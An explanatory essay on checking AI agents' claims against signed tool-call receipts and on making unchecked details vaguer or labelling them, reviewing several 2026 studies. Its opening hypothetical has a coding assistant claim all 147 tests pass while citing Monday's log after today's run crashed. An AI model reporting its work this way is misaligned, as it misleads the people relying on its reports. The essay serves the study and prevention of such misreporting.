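A claim can accurately cite a genuine log that records a different event. Suppose a coding assistant ran the full test suite on Monday and all 147 tests passed. Today it changes the code, and the test run crashes halfway through. It replies that all 147 tests pass and attaches Monday's log. The log is genuine, has a valid signature, and contains the number 147, but it records a test of the code before today's change.

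Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, designed a receipt for each claim that prevents this kind of swap. Leaving out a fixed label at the start, it contains this hash, where ‖ means that the parts are joined end to end:

D = SHA256(D_exec ‖ h_c ‖ ρ_c ‖ H_R ‖ H_m)

- *D_exec* is a hash of everything the agent did in this run, in order, up to and including the answer.
- *h_c* is a hash of the claim's exact words.
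- *ρ_c* is the claim's position in the answer.
- *H_R* is a hash of the references to the cited passages, including their positions and text.
- *H_m* is a hash of a manifest that identifies the run and its collection of documents.

A checking program recalculates D from the stored records. If someone attaches Monday's evidence to today's sentence, at least one part changes and the result no longer matches. The program also checks that the cited source is in the version the agent read.

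The group tested this with 1,280 substitutions, moving claims, evidence or source versions from one record to another. The full check caught 1,275 and wrongly rejected about 0.3% of valid receipts. When the group attached a claim to the wrong record, an ordinary citation with a separate log exposed the swap only 18% of the time. Giving the citation and the log the same run number raised this to 23%, while the full check reached 99%.

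None of this establishes that the cited passage supports the claim, a question Hu and colleagues deliberately keep separate. In another test, they damaged valid receipts in nine ways, such as by changing a quotation or the order of events, and the check rejected all 144. But it passed all 16 misleading claims they tried that used the same words as their sources.

The misleading claims passed because that experiment's support test only compared words. It accepted a claim if at least half of the claim's distinct words appeared in the passage, ignoring single-character words and numbers. Suppose the log contains "147 tests ran, 8 failed" and the assistant writes "147 tests ran, none failed". Four of the claim's five words are in the log, so the claim scores 80% and passes. The test skips the 8 because it has only one digit.

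A stricter rule that also looks for conflicting numbers, names and negations accepted 7% of the unsupported claims in a test of 384 pairs of claims and passages, compared with 32% for word matching. It accepted 9% when the claims were misleading in ways the group hadn't used to adjust the rule. So even a system with a nearly perfect check for tampering can still misjudge whether a passage supports a claim.

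### Quotation, compression or inference

How a claim should be checked depends on how closely it follows the evidence. In Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, a model that answers questions about images writes a record for each sentence. The record names the tool call, the part of its output that supports the sentence, and one of three relations:

- *Quotation*: the sentence repeats the output, as in "147 passed".
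- *Compression*: it summarises the output, as in "every parser test passed" after a list of 30 results.
- *Inference*: it draws a conclusion, as in "the change didn't break the parser".

(The examples here are from testing software, not from the study.) A checker confirms that the tool call took place, that the evidence is authentic, and that the relation is reasonable. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the results are multiplied, so a single failure makes the record invalid. The model's reward in training works in a similar way:

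reward = correct × traceable × (w₀ + w₁ × share of tool calls cited)

"Correct" is 1 if the final answer is right, and "traceable" is 1 if every record in the answer is valid. The weights w₀ and w₁ are fixed. A right answer with one made-up record therefore earns nothing, but a grader that only counted sources would reward it.

The group applied this to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model already trained on examples to write such records. Its accuracy rose from 73.6% to 78.2%, its score for traceable answers rose from 77.5% to 93.6%, and it made 14% fewer tool calls. When the group removed the "traceable" part of the reward, the score for traceable answers still reached 91.7%, so rewarding valid records can't have been the main reason for the improvement. Removing that part did make the records match the reference evidence less well.

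A language model also helped judge the records, so its errors affect both the training and the scores. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid record doesn't prove that the model used the evidence.

### Line 412 and the 147 tests

Suppose there are three receipts, all with valid signatures, for the work behind the assistant's reply in the parser example:

1. At 10:02, the assistant read `src/http/parser.c` with line numbers. The function started at line 412.
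2. At 10:05, it edited the file, adding a length check inside the function and three lines near the top.
3. At 10:07, it ran the full test suite. The log shows 147 passed, none failed and none skipped.

| Claim | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The function is at line 412 | This was true at 10:02, but the function now starts at line 415 |
| Version 2.8.3 introduced the bug | No receipt covers the version history |
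| All 147 tests pass | The number matches, and the run started after the last edit |
| The crash comes from `parse_header()` | The file's contents fit this explanation but don't establish it |

A check that only matches the number against the receipt would approve line 412. To detect the problem, the software has to compare the version of the file the assistant read with the current one. Hu and colleagues include this comparison, and it rejected 99.5% of outdated passages in their tests.

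The claim about the tests passes every check. The software can confirm that the call ran, succeeded and covered the whole suite, that the log contains the figure 147, and that nobody changed the code afterwards.

Now suppose the assistant concludes that the crash is fixed. But the server crashes when a header contains an empty name, which the assistant's length check doesn't prevent. None of the 147 tests includes such a header. The server crashes again that night, even though "all 147 tests pass" is true and every detail the assistant cited matches what a tool returned.

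Checking these receipts would not have revealed this, because the missing evidence is a test that nobody wrote. As with curl's bug reports, receipts for a test that crashed the old code and passed with the new code would be much better evidence.

### What receipts leave open

All these methods rely on whoever makes the record. Hu and colleagues calculate their hash after the agent has answered, so the hash protects the log from later changes but would also preserve any false entry already in it. In Maxwell's system, an agent that can run shell commands directly could act without producing a receipt.

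The kind of signature determines who can check a receipt. NabaOS uses the same secret key to sign and to verify, so anyone who can verify a receipt could also forge one. Epistemic Guard uses a pair of keys, which lets outsiders verify a receipt without being able to make one. Neither arrangement protects a customer from a company that runs both the agent and the recorder. Mason and Anand make the related point that outsiders can check a system's honesty only if its owner chooses to release the necessary records.

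Tools can also be wrong. If a server reports success for an action it didn't carry out, the receipt is still valid. In Basu's test, 98.7% of claims with the highest rating were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned wrong data. Accuracy is probably lower for tools that often return outdated results, like the health check in an earlier case that reached the old version of a service.

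Inferences are the hardest to check because they don't correspond to any single observation. NabaOS confirms that an inference's premises appear in the receipts but doesn't test whether the conclusion follows from them.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influenced it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. A complete record of the run would show that the agent read the note, and a careless auditor might mistake that for support. The survey also found that few of the systems had any reported protection against tampering with their records.

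### What products offer now

Inserted quotations are already available commercially through Anthropic's citation feature, which the company offers with all its active models as of November 2026. The feature covers documents that the developer supplies and can cite only text, so it cannot cite a scanned PDF without readable text.

It also doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim. If a developer asks for only JSON, the response may contain few citations or none. Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field instead, then checking that each field has a value and a citation.

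Signed receipts come mainly from open-source tools that a developer has to install. Besides Epistemic Guard, Maxwell describes Pipelock, which inspects the traffic between an agent and its tools and signs receipts for it. Both support AER-1, a draft standard that would let one company's software check another's receipts. Epistemic Guard accepted all 22 of the standard's valid sample receipts and rejected all 36 invalid ones. The samples test a receipt's format, not how well a program compares receipts with an agent's sentences, the step where Epistemic Guard raised most of its false alarms.

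## Should a model say less when it has not checked?

When a system has no record of checking a detail, it can look the detail up, delete it, label it as unchecked or replace it with something less exact. Researchers call the last option *back-off*. For example, "version 2.8.3 introduced the bug" might become "one of the 2.8 releases introduced the bug". In tests, back-off removes many unsupported details and loses little useful content. But it suits dates and places better than DOIs, and the vaguer claim may also be unchecked.

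### Why people prefer to be exact

People face the same choice when they aren't sure of a number. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe it as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one of their 1995 studies, people were told that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and compared two estimates of that number, "140–150" and "50–300". Only the second range contains 159, but 90% of them thought the first was better.

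This isn't as strange as it sounds. The first range misses by only nine, while someone who hears "50–300" hardly knows more than before.

Yaniv and Foster (1997) point out in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that a listener can tell immediately whether an estimate is informative, but usually learns only later whether it was accurate. A person who rates AI answers without looking anything up is in a similar position.

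Even explicit instructions may not make people vague enough. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, only 43% of the ranges did. The ranges would have had to be about 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Overconfidence probably explains part of this, but the ranges were also not significantly wider than those of another group told to answer as if a friend had asked.

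In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2002), Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer studied how people choose between an exact answer and a safe one. Forty students answered 40 general-knowledge questions twice, once with a narrow range and once with a wide one (two years and ten years for the fall of the Berlin Wall). They then picked the answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

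The narrow answers were right 32% of the time and the wide ones 75%. Students picked the narrow answer for 41% of the questions, and 59% of their final answers were right. They had some idea of which narrow answers to trust, since half of those they picked were right, compared with 21% of those they did not pick.

These choices roughly fit the rule of giving the most exact answer that seems likely enough to be right. The rule works only as well as people can judge their own accuracy. In a second experiment, students were completely certain of some narrow answers, but only 69% of those were right.

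Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, add that an answer has to be informative enough to be worth giving. Someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out could safely say "between 1880 and 1970", but it would sound ridiculous. In their experiments, people who knew little often gave an answer they weren't confident in rather than a uselessly vague one. They could avoid both when they were allowed to say "don't know".

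### Choosing claim by claim

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, apply a similar rule to AI answers, using evidence instead of a feeling of confidence. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes a draft.
2. The system splits the draft into claims and writes a coarser version of each.
3. A scoring program rates how well the available evidence supports the exact and the coarse version.
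4. The system keeps the exact version if its score reaches one threshold. Otherwise it uses the coarse version if that reaches a second threshold, and it omits the claim if neither does.

To compare policies, the group uses this utility formula for an answer with m claims:

U = (1/m) × Σ [w·y − e·(1 − y)]

For each claim, y is 1 if the evidence supports the version in the answer and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1 for an exact claim, 0.6 for a coarse one and 0 for an omitted one. The value e is 1 if the claim appears in any form and 0 otherwise. A supported claim therefore scores w, an unsupported one scores −1, and an omitted one scores 0.

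Suppose a coding assistant names the file and line number of a parser bug, reports a test result, and says that version 2.8.3 introduced the bug. It has evidence for the first three claims. For the fourth, it has run only the last 2.7 release, which worked, and 2.8.5, which crashed. These runs support the claim that one of the 2.8 releases introduced the bug, but not that it was 2.8.3.

| Version claim | Calculation | Utility |
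|---|---|---|
| Stays exact | (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 | 0.5 |
| Omitted | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 | 0.75 |
| Coarsened | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6) / 4 | 0.9 |

The formula also implies how sure the system should be before it keeps an exact claim. If the chance that the evidence supports the claim is p, the expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A coarse version that is certain to be supported scores 0.6, so the exact one is better only if p is above 0.8. An uncertain coarse version is better than omitting the claim only if its chance of support is above 0.625.

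Support scores aren't exact probabilities, so the group calibrated the thresholds on separate data. It considered only pairs of thresholds for which it could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the remaining claims lacked support, and chose the pair with the highest utility.

The main test used 2,280 questions from LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long factual answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the drafts, which contained 11,705 claims:

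| Policy | Claims left | Share with support | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or reject whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete weak claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Back-off, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Back-off, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Back-off with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

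Calibrated back-off reduced the number of unsupported claims from about 900 to 150, but deletion alone achieved about five-sixths of the gain in utility. The published figures imply that calibrated back-off made only about 260 claims less specific and omitted 620, while keeping almost the same number of exact claims as deletion did. Making claims less specific therefore made a fairly small difference here, partly because most of the draft was already supported.

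Back-off can go too far. The fixed thresholds made about 2,100 claims vaguer, but the answers had only about 80 fewer unsupported claims than with calibrated thresholds.

### Using the model's own uncertainty

Other methods don't compare each claim with evidence. They estimate how sure the model is, so they can work closed-book.

Goren and colleagues propose selective abstraction, in which the model rates its confidence in each claim and writes increasingly vague versions of the doubtful ones. A birth date might become a month and year, then just a year. The model rates these versions too, and the system picks the most specific one whose rating is above a chosen threshold.

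Instead of giving every coarse claim a weight of 0.6, Goren and colleagues measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

I = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information. (The measure depends on who is in Wikidata, and it doesn't reflect what a particular reader needs.)

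The group tested five models on biographies and LongFact questions. It compared abstraction with deletion by adding up the error rate over different amounts of retained information. On average, this total was 20.7% lower with abstraction for biographies and 13.2% lower for LongFact.

AI judges also compared 100 pairs of answers for usefulness, preferring the abstracted answer in 58 and the original in 21, with 21 ties. Abstraction helps less when a model makes fewer mistakes. For GPT-5.2, the abstracted answer won only 3 of 20 pairs and lost 12. In many of the losses, the two answers seemed equally correct, but the original contained more detail.

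In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) measure a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question repeatedly. They took 100 answers per question from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and grouped those with the same meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they added similar ones in steps and had GPT-4o write a statement covering the set at each step. For example, if the most common answer for the date of Brexit was 2020, they would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 was more frequent.

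They then used half of the questions to find how large a set they needed for a chosen level of accuracy. The result had a statistical guarantee, which held when they tested it on the other half. The guarantee covers average accuracy on similar questions, so a reader can't apply it to a single statement.

Jiang and colleagues report that their method made a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o scores 38.2%. But they changed the grading to accept answers less specific than the reference, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

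The researchers also trained a model to do the rewriting, and one example shows how much detail it can remove. Given a claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, the model first cut the date to 1994. When they asked for more certainty, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

### Training a model to choose

These methods edit an answer after the model has written it. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) instead trained four models to choose the level of detail themselves. Much of the training data came from asking each model 20 times for the birth and death dates and places of famous people. For each fact, they took the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers shared. If the answers disagreed about Einstein's birthday but agreed on 1879, the model learned to answer with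 the year. If fewer than 16 agreed at any level of detail, it learned to say that it didn't know.

Their utility for a correct date depends on how far it narrows down a period of 1,000 years. An exact day scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. The table shows the results for dates, with utilities on this scale:

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after | Utility before | Utility after | Utility with one fixed level |
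|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 56.0% | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 69.5% | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 70.1% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 62.6% | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

For the last column, Ellinger and Groh took the untrained model's answers and reduced any date more precise than a chosen level to that level. They used the level that gave each model its best score, the century for LFM and the year for the others. This alone raised Ministral's accuracy from 38% to 75%, so many of its wrong dates had the right year.

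Training did better than this simple cut for Ministral and Qwen, made almost no difference for LFM, and did worse for Gemma, the largest model. Results for places were also mixed. Ministral's accuracy fell from 44% to 32%, but its utility rose because it made fewer heavily penalized errors.

Gemma also abstained less often after training. In a test on other kinds of facts, Ellinger and Groh found 1,103 questions on which the untrained model had done better. In 916 of them, the trained model answered incorrectly where the untrained one had abstained.

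A model's answers can also agree and still be false. A model can learn a false date and repeat it 20 times, and this training would then teach it to keep giving that exact date.

### When a vaguer answer doesn't help

One objection to saying less is that a system can look more accurate just by being vague. When Ellinger and Groh reduced LFM's dates to the century, 87% of its answers were right, but its utility was only 0.03. In another comparison, which counted any correct answer as better than a wrong one, a generic reply such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model, including those Ellinger and Groh had trained.

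Huang and colleagues warn that back-off could make weak systems seem trustworthy. They want developers to report how much supported detail remains as well as how many claims have support. Reporting both makes it harder to score well on a benchmark by being vague, but someone reading a single vague answer still can't tell what the system left out.

Another objection is that technical work often needs the exact detail. A programmer who wants to install the last version without the bug needs more than "one of the 2.8 releases". The coarse claim may be useless to that programmer, and a weight of 0.6 is far too high. With a weight of 0, even a well-supported coarse claim would score no better than an omitted one.

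Whether a model can usefully say less also depends on the kind of detail. A birth year without the day and month is still a fact, but a DOI without its last digits doesn't lead to any article. A function's name is a good replacement for a line number and remains useful when the lines move.

When a system can check an unsupported detail, doing so is usually the best response. Huang and colleagues suggest that a claim that fails the exact threshold could trigger another search or a human review. The coding assistant could run versions 2.8.2 and 2.8.3, which might take less time than carefully explaining what it doesn't know. Saying less makes more sense when the system has no way to check or the detail isn't worth the effort.

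For readers who want to know what the system checked, the most serious objection is that they can't learn this from a coarse claim. "One of the 2.8 releases" could come from two test runs or from a vague memory. Goren and colleagues caution against treating an abstracted answer as verified and recommend telling users when a system has used abstraction.

Back-off could still make exact claims more informative. In Huang and colleagues' test, the evidence supported 92.3% of the exact claims in the drafts, or about 12 for every unsupported one. Deleting the weak claims raised the ratio to about 80 to one. A reader who knew that a system worked this way could reasonably rely more on its exact claims, but only if the system compares claims with evidence. If it uses the model's confidence instead, a date that the model produces consistently will stay exact even though nobody looked it up.

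### Keeping the detail with a label

The assistant could also keep the exact detail and state where it came from: "Version 2.8.3 introduced the bug (recalled, not checked)." The forum post *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* makes a similar argument about forecasts. A forecaster who puts the chance of a famine at 12% might round it to 10% to avoid sounding overconfident. But readers can't tell whether 10% is rounded, so it would be better to keep the 12% and state separately how firm it is.

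A detail labelled as unchecked can also be easier to check than a vaguer claim. A programmer can start with version 2.8.3 instead of trying every 2.8 release, and anyone can open a remembered DOI to see where it leads. Such a label is less suitable for a package name, because a reader who ignores it might install malware.

It is uncertain whether readers would use such a label. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested a related idea on 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with AI help. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw no information about the AI's uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on the less certain words.

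Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked reliable. Scores for each step led people to search the web less and open fewer links, as if the scores could replace checking. None of the three displays reliably improved people's accuracy. But the questions were hard, and the AI's uncertainty scores could be low even when it was wrong. A label based on a tool record would give readers better information than these scores did.

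Labels can also affect how people see unlabeled content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images made people more susceptible to misleading images that weren't AI-generated. They may have taken the missing label as a sign of truth, although an earlier study of headlines found no such effect. Similarly, if an assistant labels only one of its five unchecked details, readers may assume somebody checked the other four.

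A warning may also change what people think of a system without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings about the flattery made them think the chatbot was less objective, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. A basic notice that they were talking to an AI did not measurably change even their opinion of it.

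Readers who notice a "not checked" label may still not check the detail themselves. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often users of several chatbots looked at references. ChatGPT's users looked most often, but they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on about 12%.

These studies tested confidence scores, warnings and references, but not labels showing whether a system had checked a detail. A direct test would show people a technical answer with an exact detail, the same detail labelled "not checked", or a less precise one. It would then measure how often people checked the answer and whether they made the right decision.

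The label itself also has to be reliable, so the software around the model should add it by looking for a matching receipt.
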